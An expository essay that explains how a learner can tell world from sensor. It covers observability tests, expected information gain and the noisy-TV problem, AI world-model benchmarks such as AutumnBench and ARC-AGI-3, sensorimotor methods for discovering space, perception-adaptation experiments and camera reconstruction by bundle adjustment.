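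This works only because the robot knows which way it moved. If it might have gone in either direction, it could have reached blue or green from either red room, so it would know where it is now but not which red room it started in.

A system is *observable* if, for every two different starting states, some sequence of actions leads to different readings. For a world with finitely many states and no chance events, a mechanical test can check this. The test starts by grouping states with the same reading into classes, here {1, 3}, {2} and {4}. If an action takes two members of a class to different classes, the test splits them. Stepping clockwise takes room 1 to {2} and room 3 to {4}, so the test separates the two red rooms. It repeats this step until no action splits a class.

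If the rooms are red, blue, red and blue, the classes are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every step takes the robot from a red room to a blue one or from a blue room to a red one, so neither class splits. The robot can walk around forever without finding out which red room it started in. In general, no sequence of actions can distinguish two states if they give the same reading and every action leads from them to another pair with the same property. This relation between states is the bisimulation that Rosas and colleagues use to shrink world models.

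The test also limits how long the robot has to search. With n states and at least two different readings, the procedure starts with two or more classes, adds at least one in each useful round, and can't end with more than n. So if no sequence of up to n − 2 actions separates two states, no longer sequence can. A ring of 100 rooms, one green and 99 red, reaches this limit if the robot can only go clockwise, because telling apart the two rooms just after the green one takes 98 steps.

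Whether this ambiguity matters again depends on the task. The two red rooms of the red-blue ring will always produce identical readings, so a robot that only predicts colours can treat them as one. It has to distinguish them if one contains a charger that the sensor doesn't detect. The robot could tell them apart by leaving a lamp in one of them, which would add a new action to the robot's options and a new reading to the ring. It still wouldn't know which one is room 1 on the building's plan.

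Control engineers have a similar test for linear systems, where s' = As + Ba and x = Cs. If the state has n coordinates, the system is observable when the stacked matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n. Take a cart with position p and velocity v, where p' = p + v and v' = v + a. A position gauge shows p now and p + v one step later, so two readings determine both coordinates. A speedometer shows v, then v + a, and its readings never depend on p. In a linear system, the learner can always subtract the known effect of its pushes, so the choice of pushes doesn't affect which states it can tell apart. In nonlinear systems it often does, as with the lamp, where the learner can tell the two poses apart only by moving the elbow.

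Observability in this sense doesn't guarantee that a single run will reveal the state. Suppose a probe has one drop of a liquid that could be A, B or C, and either of its two tests would use up the drop. Only A reacts to one test, and only C reacts to the other. For any two of the liquids, at least one test can tell them apart. But if the probe runs one test and the drop doesn't react, two liquids remain possible and there is nothing left to test.

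All of this assumes the robot has a map. Without one, a robot that walks clockwise and repeatedly sees red, blue, red, green might be in a ring of four rooms or a ring of eight with the pattern painted twice. The robot can work out the smallest number of rooms that would explain its readings, but not the actual number.

### Choosing the next reading

A robot rarely has to try movements at random, because it can estimate in advance how much each one will reveal. This is active sensing. The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

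H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Let θ be the unknown explanation, a an action and x the reading that follows it. The expected information gain is

EIG(a) = H[p(θ)] − Eₓ H[p(θ | x, a)]

The expected information gain from a reading is the current uncertainty about the explanation minus the average uncertainty after the reading. *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work and notes that this quantity equals the mutual information between the explanation and the reading.

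For example, a robot's camera shows a dark patch, which could be a smear on the lens or an object on the floor. The robot considers both equally likely, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it holds still, the next picture will show the same patch in the same place either way, so the robot's beliefs won't change and it gains 0 bits. The same is true of a hundred more pictures, for the same reason that repeated readings never revealed coin B.

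If the robot turns the camera, a smear should stay at the same place in the picture, while an object should move across it. Suppose that each explanation predicts the outcome with 95% reliability. Whatever the robot sees, it will end up 95% confident in one of the explanations. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the turn yields about 0.71 bits. A second turn, with independent errors, would add only about 0.17 bits on average, because by then there is much less left to learn.

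Turning the camera works because the smear moves with the camera and the object doesn't. Again, the robot has to know that it turned. It can't confirm every split between world and sensor this way, because no action can distinguish explanations that are relabellings of each other, such as an uneven dial and an uneven motor.

When the unknowns are continuous, designers often replace entropy with a measure based on an information matrix, which summarizes how precisely the readings determine each direction of the state. *Observability Engineering* (2026) restricts this matrix to the distinctions that readings can reveal and scores a movement by the logarithm of its determinant. The determinant multiplies the precisions of the different directions, so one very precise direction can compensate for a poor one. For example, precisions of 100 and 1 have a product of 100, so they score higher than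 two precisions of 9, whose product is 81. The paper therefore uses a separate index to check the weakest direction.

### The pull of random noise

The expected information gain has another form, which is useful for seeing what goes wrong with simpler measures:

EIG(a) = H[x | a] − E_θ H[x | θ, a]

The expected information gain is how unpredictable the next reading is, minus how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the right explanation. When the robot turns its camera, the outcome has 1 bit of unpredictability, and 0.29 bits would remain if it knew the explanation, so the gain is 0.71 bits. When it looks at a single random black-or-white pixel of television static, the outcome also has 1 bit of unpredictability, but all of it would remain, so the gain is 0.

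A robot that seeks unpredictable readings without subtracting the unpredictability due to noise would rank one pixel of static as highly as turning the camera, and ten pixels ten times as highly. *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (2024) states that skipping this subtraction is safe only when the noise does not depend on the action. Many ordinary cameras don't meet this condition, because their pictures of a dark corner are grainier than their pictures of a bright one. Without the subtraction, the robot would go to the dark corner.

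Researchers have known about this trap since the early 1990s. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber first rewarded learning agents for their own prediction errors, and the problem quickly appeared in environments with random events. Later researchers trained agents on features that help to infer the agent's own last action, so that an agent could ignore a television that changes by itself. This method fails if the agent can change the channel, because the static then depends on its actions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test in which a simulated maze contained a television and agents had an extra action that changed the channel. The test confirmed that such randomness can be a problem for agents driven by prediction error.

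The same study points out that a world without randomness can cause the same problem if the agent has a poor model or sees only part of the state. In the four-room ring, a robot that predicts the next colour from the current colour alone finds that a clockwise step from red leads to blue half the time and green half the time. To this robot, the red rooms are as random as a television. A robot that also remembers one earlier room can predict every step.

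One remedy is to reward progress instead of prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more data would reduce from noise that no amount of data would remove, such as sensor noise, and monitors whether the agent's predictions are improving. If the prediction error in front of the television is 1.0 on every visit, the agent has made no progress and can leave. If the error at an unfamiliar dial falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the agent has reason to stay. But progress depends on the learner as well as the world, so the robot without memory would make no progress in the red rooms and would leave them too, even though there is something to learn there.

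### Costs and missing explanations

Gathering information takes time and energy and can be risky, and the number of bits gained doesn't measure how useful the information is. Suppose that driving into an object would delay the robot by 10 minutes and a detour around the dark patch takes 2. If the patch is equally likely to be an object or a smear, driving on causes an average delay of 5 minutes, so the robot should take the detour. If it turns the camera first, half the time the result will point to a smear, and driving on will then cause an average delay of 0.5 minutes. The other half of the time it takes the detour. The average delay is now 1.25 minutes, so the turn is worthwhile if it takes less than 45 seconds. If the detour took only 20 seconds, the robot should take it whatever the camera showed, so the 0.71 bits gained from the turn would be useless.

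Planning many steps ahead also takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions, there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps. *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) avoids this by looking only one step ahead and adding a bonus for reaching states the agent is still uncertain about. Without such a bonus, a robot that looks one step ahead can get stuck. If its camera mount is locked, unlocking the mount reveals nothing by itself, so that action scores 0 bits, the same as holding still. Longer plans have problems too. *Active Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review, reports that even global strategies tend to do badly when uncertainty is high and information is spread thinly.

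A more basic limitation is that expected information gain considers only the explanations the learner already has. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) defines it using possible outcomes that the learner simulates from its current beliefs.

Suppose the dark patch is really a dead area on the camera's image chip, a possibility the robot has never considered. The robot turns the camera, the patch stays in the same place in the image, and the robot becomes 95% confident that it is a smear. It then wipes the lens. Wiping should remove a smear with 95% reliability and leave an object visible. The patch remains, so the odds return to even, and the robot expects to gain another 0.71 bits by turning the camera again. It could go on turning and wiping indefinitely, expecting to learn a lot each time.

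The readings suggest that both explanations are wrong. In each cycle, one of the two results contradicts the smear and the other contradicts the object, so both explanations give the pair a probability of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. After five cycles, the probability is about 1 in 4 million under either explanation. The odds between the two stay even, so a robot that tracks only the odds will miss this. It also has to check whether its best explanation predicts the readings well, and find a new one if it doesn't. Adding "something else" to the list of explanations isn't enough for planning, because the robot can't calculate what it would learn from an action unless every explanation predicts some readings.

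### Can AI agents explore an unfamiliar world?

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and AI models learn small worlds by experimenting. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 grid worlds, most of them 16 × 16 cells. They include simulations of growing plants and games such as Nim. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different outcomes.

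Each test starts with a period of free exploration. The participant receives no reward, can reset the world at any time, and decides when to stop. The participant then does one of three tasks, which together comprise 129 problems. In the first, the participant sees a sequence of partly hidden pictures and picks the missing part of the last picture from six options. In the second, a rule of the world changes and the participant has to report when. In the third, a planning task, the participant has to make part of the grid match a given arrangement.

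Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and compared them with five AI models of the time: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better in every world and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favoured people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The researchers chose the 80th percentile to represent an engaged participant, since some people make little effort in online studies. Giving the models more computation helped in 25 worlds but not in the other 18.

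The models also explored differently from people. The researchers found that resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's actions, but together made up less than 7% of each model's. Claude 4 Sonnet used no resets in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had done before it, and the models did so far less. A reset lets a learner try two actions from exactly the same state, and waiting shows what the world does without any action. Both are useful experiments that the models seemed to underuse. But for people the worlds ran in real time at three to eight frames a second, and doing nothing counted as waiting, so some of the difference in waiting may come from the interface. The researchers say they can't tell from these data whether resets caused the better scores.

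The models also often failed to revise their beliefs. In the picture task, some detected that their observations contradicted the rules they had worked out earlier, but still used those rules to answer.

These models are now more than a year old, and results on a similar benchmark have changed greatly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed it.

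The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the human baseline. A player who takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, so players do better by learning a lot from each action. The foundation tests commercial models on semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones.

| Model | Games | How the model kept its earlier reasoning | Score |
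|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard test at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard test | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard test | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official setup | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning retained and condensed | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes that the model chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Reasoning retained and condensed | 99.9% |

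The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the GPT-5.6 Sol scores from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the scores come from different tests. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

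Much of the remaining difference seems to come from memory. Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting when it kept its earlier reasoning, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting when it had only its notes. A player who forgets what an action did has to try it again or guess, like the robot in the red room. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' objection that the higher score relied on software that rival developers can't use. That is a fair objection to using the score to rank companies, but it matters less for whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar world efficiently, since the software is part of the system that did so.

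Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. In a separate setup where Astra could run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared predictions with observations. The 2025 models often failed at this kind of checking on AutumnBench. But ARC-AGI-3 scores winning, and an agent could win without being able to answer AutumnBench's questions about hidden parts or changed rules.

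Neither benchmark does much to test whether a player can separate the world from the sensor. Players receive an exact grid of colours, with no smears, blur or unknown distortion, and the main difficulty is discovering the rules. The ARC-AGI-3 paper says that the games should test reasoning rather than perception, and it gives some evidence that perception was not what limited the early models. In one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a hand-built strategy but kept the pictures the same. ARC Prize also cautions that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world.

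The general framework behind AutumnBench would let us test whether a learner can separate the environment from perception, because it allows the test world to differ from the original in how it produces readings as well as in its rules. AutumnBench's own change-detection task changes only a rule. A version that sometimes recoloured the display instead, and asked the participant whether the rule or the display had changed, would be much closer to the smeared-lens problem.

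## Discovering space by moving sensors of unknown kind

The robot with the dark patch in its picture could distinguish a smear from an object because it had a signal that its camera had turned. The problem is much harder for a learner that receives one list of numbers and outputs another, without being told which inputs come from a camera or a microphone, or which output turns a wheel. At first, it has no basis for inferring that it has a body or that space exists.

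### Changes the learner can undo

The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested more than a century ago that a learner with sensors of unknown kind could discover space through the changes it can undo by moving. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) illustrates this with a red ball. If the ball moves one metre away, the picture on the eye changes, but walking one metre in the same direction restores the old picture. If the ball turns blue, walking cannot restore it.

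At first, the learner can sort changes only by whether they happen while it varies its motor commands or while it keeps them fixed. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) points out that each group includes changes that have nothing to do with space, such as a change in a sensor's sensitivity in the first group or in an object's colour in the second. Only spatial changes occur in both groups. Moving a cup to the left has the same effect on the readings as moving the eye to the right, so if the cup moves left, the eye can cancel the change by moving left too.

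In this setting the state has two parts, the body's pose, which the motor command m determines, and the surroundings w. The reading is x = g(m, w). A change in the surroundings from w to w' is *compensable* if some new command m' restores the old reading:

g(m', w') = g(m, w)

This condition depends only on whether two readings are equal, so the meaning of the numbers doesn't matter. Swapping the wires or replacing every dial with a nonlinear one keeps equal readings equal and different readings different. In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues prove that two sets of sensors agree on all these equalities exactly when one set of readings is an invertible recoding of the other. Their example is a light sensor near a single lamp. Its readings depend on how it works, but they are equal at all points on a sphere centered on the lamp.

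### Counting dimensions

In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned this idea into a procedure that lets a simulated organism work out the dimension of its space. *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a later reimplementation by the Neurorobotics Project, lists the steps.

The learner first holds its motor command fixed while the surroundings change, and discards every reading that stays constant. Those readings, such as joint angles, describe only the body. It then makes small random changes to its commands while the surroundings stay still, and counts the independent directions in which the remaining readings vary. Call this number p. Next it keeps the command fixed while the surroundings vary, which gives e, and finally it lets both vary, which gives b. The number of independent compensable movements is

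d = p + e − b

For small changes, the effects of moving the body and moving the surroundings add up. A direction of change that each can produce on its own counts twice in p + e but only once in b, so p + e − b is the number of directions they share.

For example, suppose a robot on a straight track senses two lamps that can each slide along the same track. Moving the robot changes the readings in one independent way, and moving the lamps changes them in two. Moving both the robot and the lamps still changes the readings in only two independent ways, because they depend only on where the lamps are relative to the robot. Adding the first two counts and subtracting the third gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, the dimension of the track.

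Philipona and colleagues simulated a much larger case, a rat's head with 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers. The simulation mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 numbers, and the learner had 300 motor outputs, which jointly controlled 16 quantities. Six of these set the head's position and orientation. Each eye had three more for its orientation, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids.

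Varying the motors gave 14 dimensions instead of 16, because an eye's pupil and eyelids both change only how much light gets in. Varying the surroundings, nine lamps that could each move in three dimensions, gave 27. The researchers then combined the two sets of directions without a separate run in which everything moved. Only 35 of the 41 directions were independent. The difference, 6, is the number of independent ways to move a rigid object in three-dimensional space: three directions of travel and three axes of rotation.

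The 35 makes sense because moving all the lamps together can imitate any movement of the head, but not one eye turning on its own or one pupil opening. The two eyes have eight such movements between them, and 27 + 8 = 35.

The procedure also finds the commands that produce the shared movements. Random commands turned the eyes and head without coordination, while the six commands the algorithm found moved the head as a rigid whole.

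The answer depends on what the surroundings contain and what the body can do, as some small cases show. They assume that the sensors are good enough to locate every lamp relative to the robot:

| Body and surroundings | Motors alone | Surroundings alone | Both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a track, two lamps | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with a pupil and lamps that can dim | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
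| Rigid head in three dimensions, one lamp | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rigid head in three dimensions, two lamps | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Rigid head in three dimensions, three lamps not in a line | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

If there is only one lamp, the head can circle it, always facing it the same way, without changing the readings. The learner doesn't count these movements, so three-dimensional space seems to have too few ways to move. The pupil has the opposite effect, because narrowing it restores the readings when all the lamps get brighter, so the learner counts brightness as an extra dimension of "space". The notes in Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* predict the same extra dimension for an organism that controls its own pupils. The simulated rat didn't have this problem because its lamps had a fixed brightness.

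Counting dimensions from measurements is also error-prone, because a direction with no real effect rarely measures exactly zero. Philipona and colleagues therefore looked for the largest drop between successive measured strengths. They say their earlier method needed unrealistic accuracy. The sample run in the Neurorobotics Project code printed 10 + 5 − 11 = 4 for two freely moving eyes and three lamps, which should give 12 + 9 − 15 = 6.

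### What the number leaves out

A count of 3 could come from a robot that slides and turns on a floor, with two directions of travel and one axis of rotation, or from a robot that moves in three dimensions but never turns. To distinguish them, the learner has to try its movements in different orders. Two steps in different directions lead to the same place in either order, but order matters when a step is combined with a turn. If the robot steps forward one metre and then makes a quarter turn to the left, it ends up one metre ahead of its starting point. If it turns first, it ends up one metre to the left. Philipona and colleagues had only begun experiments on this, so their six movements were arbitrary mixtures of shifts and turns. They described finding separate objects as a later goal.

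The procedure also requires unusual conditions. The surroundings must stay still while the learner tries out its motors, and move while it holds its commands fixed. A naive learner can keep its own commands constant, but it can't check that nothing else is moving. In the simulation, the researchers arranged these conditions.

The count also says nothing about distance. Terekhov and O'Regan show how compensation can supply an even scale. Their simplest agent has a single light cell that slides inside its body, and a gauge that reports the cell's position on an unknown, distorted scale. Suppose the gauge shows y² when the cell is at y, so that positions 1, 2 and 3 read 1, 4 and 9. If the whole scene shifts by one unit, the light that the cell found at gauge reading 1 is now at 4, and the light it found at 4 is now at 9. The agent can record these pairs:

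1 → 4, 4 → 9, 9 → 16

The list is the same for any scene that shifts by one unit, because it depends only on the shift and the gauge. A two-unit shift takes 1 to 9 and 4 to 16, which is the same as applying the first list twice. The agent can therefore infer that the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 cover equal distances, although the readings differ by 3 and 5. The unit of length stays unknown, as with the cart's equal pushes.

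Terekhov and O'Regan simulated a two-dimensional version with nine light cells on a sliding retina and eight unevenly placed position sensors. The agent scanned a scene of 200 lights, jumped to a new place and scanned again, then paired the retina positions where all nine cells gave nearly the same readings. This produced 8,281 lists, one for each jump. The agent could then recognize the same displacement whether a circle, a square, a triangle or a star had moved. It could also tell a shifted circle from a stretched one, and check whether a path of several jumps led to the same place as a single jump. The scene stayed frozen during each scan, and the scans covered a grid of 201 × 201 positions, so the simulation is better evidence that the information exists than that a real robot could gather it quickly.

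### Which space does the agent find?

This method finds whatever the agent's actions can compensate for, which need not be physical space. The sliding retina couldn't rotate, so its agent would treat an object's position as spatial but its orientation as a property like colour.

In Terekhov and O'Regan's strangest example, the agent can't move at all. It has one hair cell that vibrates most strongly at a certain pitch, and it can change that pitch by stiffening the cell's attachment. Its surroundings are notes and chords. When a chord moves up by a musical interval, the agent can retune its cell to recover the old readings, and the same adjustment works for every chord. The agent therefore develops a "space" in which the places are pitches and a melody is a moving object. The natural scale of this space is logarithmic, since moving up an octave doubles every frequency. The learner with the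 cart arrived at a logarithmic scale in much the same way, because each push multiplied the cart's distance from a wall.

Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that our own space might likewise be a construct, and that physical space might not exist. The example supports a weaker conclusion. The agent is wrong about which physical quantity it has found, but the regularity is real, and the agent can use it to predict what retuning will do.

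Other work uses a robot arm with a simulated eye at its end. Several arm postures can put the eye in the same place, and in any given scene these postures all give the same picture. A learner can use this to group postures without knowing anything about joints. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), an agent recovered a space shaped like a plane (the eye's position) combined with a circle (its orientation). Laflaquière and colleagues went further by using compensable changes, which let a similar agent recover regular distances as well as which positions are neighbours. Their theory assumes that the motors position the arm instantly, so momentum plays no role.

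### Building a map from unlabelled numbers

Six years before the work on the rat, Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, took a more practical approach. Their simulated robot moved on two treads in a 6 by 4 metre room with some extra walls and obstacles. The learner received 29 unlabelled numbers: 24 distance readings from a ring around the robot, one of them stuck at 0.2, a battery voltage, and four compass values.

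The learner first tried random motor commands, each for one second, over five minutes. It then calculated the average gap between the readings of every pair of sensors. If one sensor gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 while another gives 0.52, 0.57 and 0.71, the average gap is 0.02. Neighbouring distance sensors tend to have small gaps because they face nearly the same part of the wall. The learner also compared how often each sensor gave each value, which separates, for example, an on-off touch sensor from a light meter.

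Sensors on opposite sides of the ring give dissimilar readings, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them. The learner followed such chains to group the 23 working distance sensors, and left the broken one, the battery and the four compass values on their own. It then looked for an arrangement of points whose distances from each other matched the average gaps. Two dimensions were enough, and the points formed a ring with a space where the broken sensor was.

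Once the learner had laid out the ring, it could measure how patterns moved around it. It tried 32 combinations of the two tread speeds in many places, averaged the movement each one produced, and looked for independent types of motion. This gave it one control for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards. It then learned to follow paths and return to chosen readings, and reduced the continuous room to a finite set of views and actions that existing map-learning methods could handle.

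The method requires more of the sensors than compensation does. If every other distance sensor showed 1 minus the distance, neighbours would no longer have similar readings and the grouping would fail, but Philipona and colleagues' count would not change. However, the method did not require the room's walls to move. The simulated sensors had no noise and the robot had no inertia. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later called this "a very restricted version of this problem" and set out to extend it to physical robots.

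### A two-wheeled robot in a square room

Warutumo and wa Maina (2025), in *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System*, examined how a room looks through sensors like these. They simulated a round robot with two wheels, 16 distance sensors and a compass in an empty arena of 10 by 10 metres. The robot drove at random wheel speeds, which changed every five seconds. They plotted its path over 300,000 steps.

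They then took straight lines and regular grids in the room and looked up the readings at each point. In the space of sensor readings, the lines became curves and the grid squares stretched or shrank, depending on the robot's heading. Some of this distortion must come from the sensors, whose readings are not proportional to distance, and some comes from the room's shape. If the robot drives straight, the distance along a beam to a wall changes at a constant rate, but the rate changes abruptly when the beam passes a corner and hits the next wall.

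Without noise, places with similar readings were mostly close together in the room, but with noise, some distant places had similar readings and some neighbouring places had different ones. Readings also varied more near the walls, where a small turn changes the distances more.

When the researchers clustered only readings taken at nearly the same heading, a standard rule of thumb suggested four clusters, which matched the areas near the four walls. The restriction on heading matters because a square room looks the same after a quarter turn. A robot near the north wall facing north gets the same 16 distances as one in the corresponding place near the east wall facing east, and only their compass readings differ.

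This is good evidence that the readings preserve some of the room's layout, but weaker evidence that the robot learned anything, because the researchers did the clustering afterwards and used the true positions to interpret the clusters. They write that the robot navigated successfully, but the only behaviour they report is the random walk, with no goals to reach and no comparison with another robot. The robot also could not have used the dimension count, because its surroundings never changed. This means that e is 0 and b equals p, so the difference is 0.

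### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Terekhov and O'Regan cite a well-known kitten experiment, published by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963, as evidence that action matters in animals too. Held and Hein kept most of the kittens in the dark for their first two or three months, then put them in pairs into a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements turned a beam that carried the other in a small gondola. Both saw roughly the same changing stripes, but only the walking kitten controlled the changes.

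After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop, while their riding partners did not. The riders caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light.

A rider receives plenty of visual change but can't compensate for it. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The riders could still move their legs inside the gondola and learned that doing so had no effect on what they saw, and such misleading experience may be worse than none. Riding may also hold a kitten's attention less than walking. With only ten pairs, chance differences between animals could also have played a part, although the contrast was very consistent.

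All the tests also required a movement, so a kitten that sees the drop but hasn't linked the sight to its paws would fail the same way as one that can't see depth. The quick recovery fits either explanation.

Even an animal that can move has problems if it sees too little variety. Terekhov and O'Regan also cite a 1970 study by Blakemore and Cooper, in which kittens raised among vertical stripes failed to notice when horizontal objects moved. The head with one lamp had a similar problem, because its surroundings contained too little to reveal every movement.

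### Goggles, and what adapts

Adults who already have a sense of space can adapt to a new distortion. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down and reversed left and right. One of his experiments lasted eight days. He reached the wrong way at first but gradually learned to get around. He also reported that the scene sometimes seemed upright, and readers have disagreed ever since about what he meant.

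Goggles that turn the view upside down produce an invertible distortion, so a wearer can in principle compensate for it perfectly without the view ever coming to look upright. Accurate reaching therefore doesn't show how the world looks to the wearer. David Linden and colleagues tested this in 1999 with four people who wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. All four learned to act skilfully, but the world still looked upside down to them.

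Prisms that shift the view sideways allow a sharper test. Suppose a volunteer looks through a prism that shifts everything 10° to the right and practises pointing with one hand until it hits the target. When the prism comes off, that hand will miss to the left. If vision has changed, the other hand should miss as well, but the trained hand should still point correctly at a sound. If the felt position of the trained arm has changed, the trained hand should miss the sound too, and the other hand should be accurate.

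Charles Harris reported in 1963 that volunteers mostly showed the second pattern. Their trained hand missed seen and heard targets by similar amounts, and little of the error transferred to the other hand. A purely motor correction for seen targets would not explain the errors with sounds. The training seems to have changed how the volunteers perceived their arm, not how they perceived the visual scene. John Hay and Herbert Pick found in 1966 that when people wore prisms for several days, the change in felt arm position was large early on and then declined, while a change in seen direction slowly grew.

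## Cameras: recovering the scene and the lens together

In the prism experiments, researchers needed careful tests to tell which part of a volunteer's perception had changed. Engineers who reconstruct a scene from photographs have a similar problem, because the scene's shape, the camera's position and the lens all affect every picture. They can usually recover all three from the pictures alone. Surveyors do this to turn drone photographs into maps, and film studios do it to place computer graphics in live footage.

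Doing this on a moving robot took longer. Linton, Morgan and colleagues (2023) recount in *New Approaches to 3D Vision* that roboticists in the 1990s could build a map if they knew where the robot was, and locate the robot if they had a map, but struggled to do both at once. By 2006 probabilistic methods had largely solved the problem, and one of them worked with a single moving camera and no motion sensors.

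### Adjusting everything together

Suppose a point is X metres to the right of a camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead. An ideal *pinhole* camera shows it at

u = f X/Z, v = f Y/Z

Here u and v are distances in pixels from the *principal point*, where the axis meets the picture, and f is the focal length, also in pixels. With f = 1,000, a lamp 1 m to the right and 10 m ahead appears 100 pixels to the right of the principal point.

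Reconstruction software first looks for points that it can match across several pictures, such as the corner of a window. It then makes a rough guess at every unknown: the position Xⱼ of each point, the orientation Rᵢ and position tᵢ of the camera for each picture, and the lens parameters K. From this guess it predicts where each point should appear and compares the prediction with the observed position xᵢⱼ. The *reprojection error* is

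E = Σ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(K, Rᵢ, tᵢ, Xⱼ)‖²

where π projects a point into a picture, and the sum covers every point j visible in each picture i. For example, if the software predicts a point at (100, 50) and it appears at (103, 46), the miss is 5 pixels and adds 25 to E. A procedure called *bundle adjustment* changes all the unknowns together, in small steps, until E stops falling.

This works because the scene stays still. Ten pictures of 100 points give 2,000 measurements. The unknowns are 300 coordinates for the points, 60 numbers for the camera's positions and orientations, and a few for the lens. An eleventh picture adds 200 measurements but only six unknowns. If the points could move freely between pictures, the eleventh picture would add 306 unknowns, and each point could be anywhere along its line of sight.

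### A wall at 10 metres or at 5

If the engineer knows the lens, enough pictures of a rigid scene normally determine everything except the scene's overall position, orientation and scale. That leaves seven unknown numbers, three for position, three for orientation and one for scale.

Suppose a camera with f = 1,000 faces a wall 10 m away and moves 1 m to the right. A mark that was straight ahead shifts 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 pixels to the left. If the wall is 5 m away and the camera moves 0.5 m, the shift is 1,000 × 0.5/5, which is also 100 pixels. If everything on the second wall is half the size, all the pictures are identical, because halving X and Z leaves X/Z unchanged. More pictures won't distinguish the two cases, because the whole scene and all the camera's movements can be scaled in the same way.

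One known length is enough to fix the scale. If a door is 2 m high and it is 1.6 units high in the reconstruction, each unit is 1.25 m. Filming a falling object can also help, since a ball in the half-size world would fall with half the usual gravitational acceleration.

An accelerometer on the camera can replace the known length. Suppose the pictures show the camera speeding up at 1 unit per second squared and later slowing down at the same rate. With gravity subtracted, the accelerometer reads 2.1 and −1.9 m/s². Then one unit must be 2 m, and the accelerometer must have a constant error of 0.1 m/s². This works only if the camera changes speed or direction, because the accelerometer reads the same at any scale when the camera moves in a straight line at a steady speed.

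### When the lens is unknown too

If the lens can be different in every picture, much more remains undetermined. To see why, write each point as X = (X, Y, Z, 1), and combine the lens, orientation and position of camera i into a 3 × 4 matrix Pᵢ. The product PᵢX gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the point's place in the picture. For any invertible 4 × 4 matrix H,

(PᵢH⁻¹)(HX) = PᵢX

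so the scene HX, filmed by the cameras PᵢH⁻¹, gives the same pictures. H has 16 entries, but multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing, so 15 numbers remain undetermined instead of seven. The result is a *projective distortion* of the scene.

For example, a camera stands between two parallel rails, 1 m from each. Dividing all three coordinates of every point by 1 + Z/10, where Z is the distance ahead in metres, moves points on the rails from 10 m and 30 m ahead to 5 m and 7.5 m ahead. Their distance from the centre line shrinks to 0.5 m and 0.25 m. The rails are still straight in this new scene, but they meet 10 m ahead.

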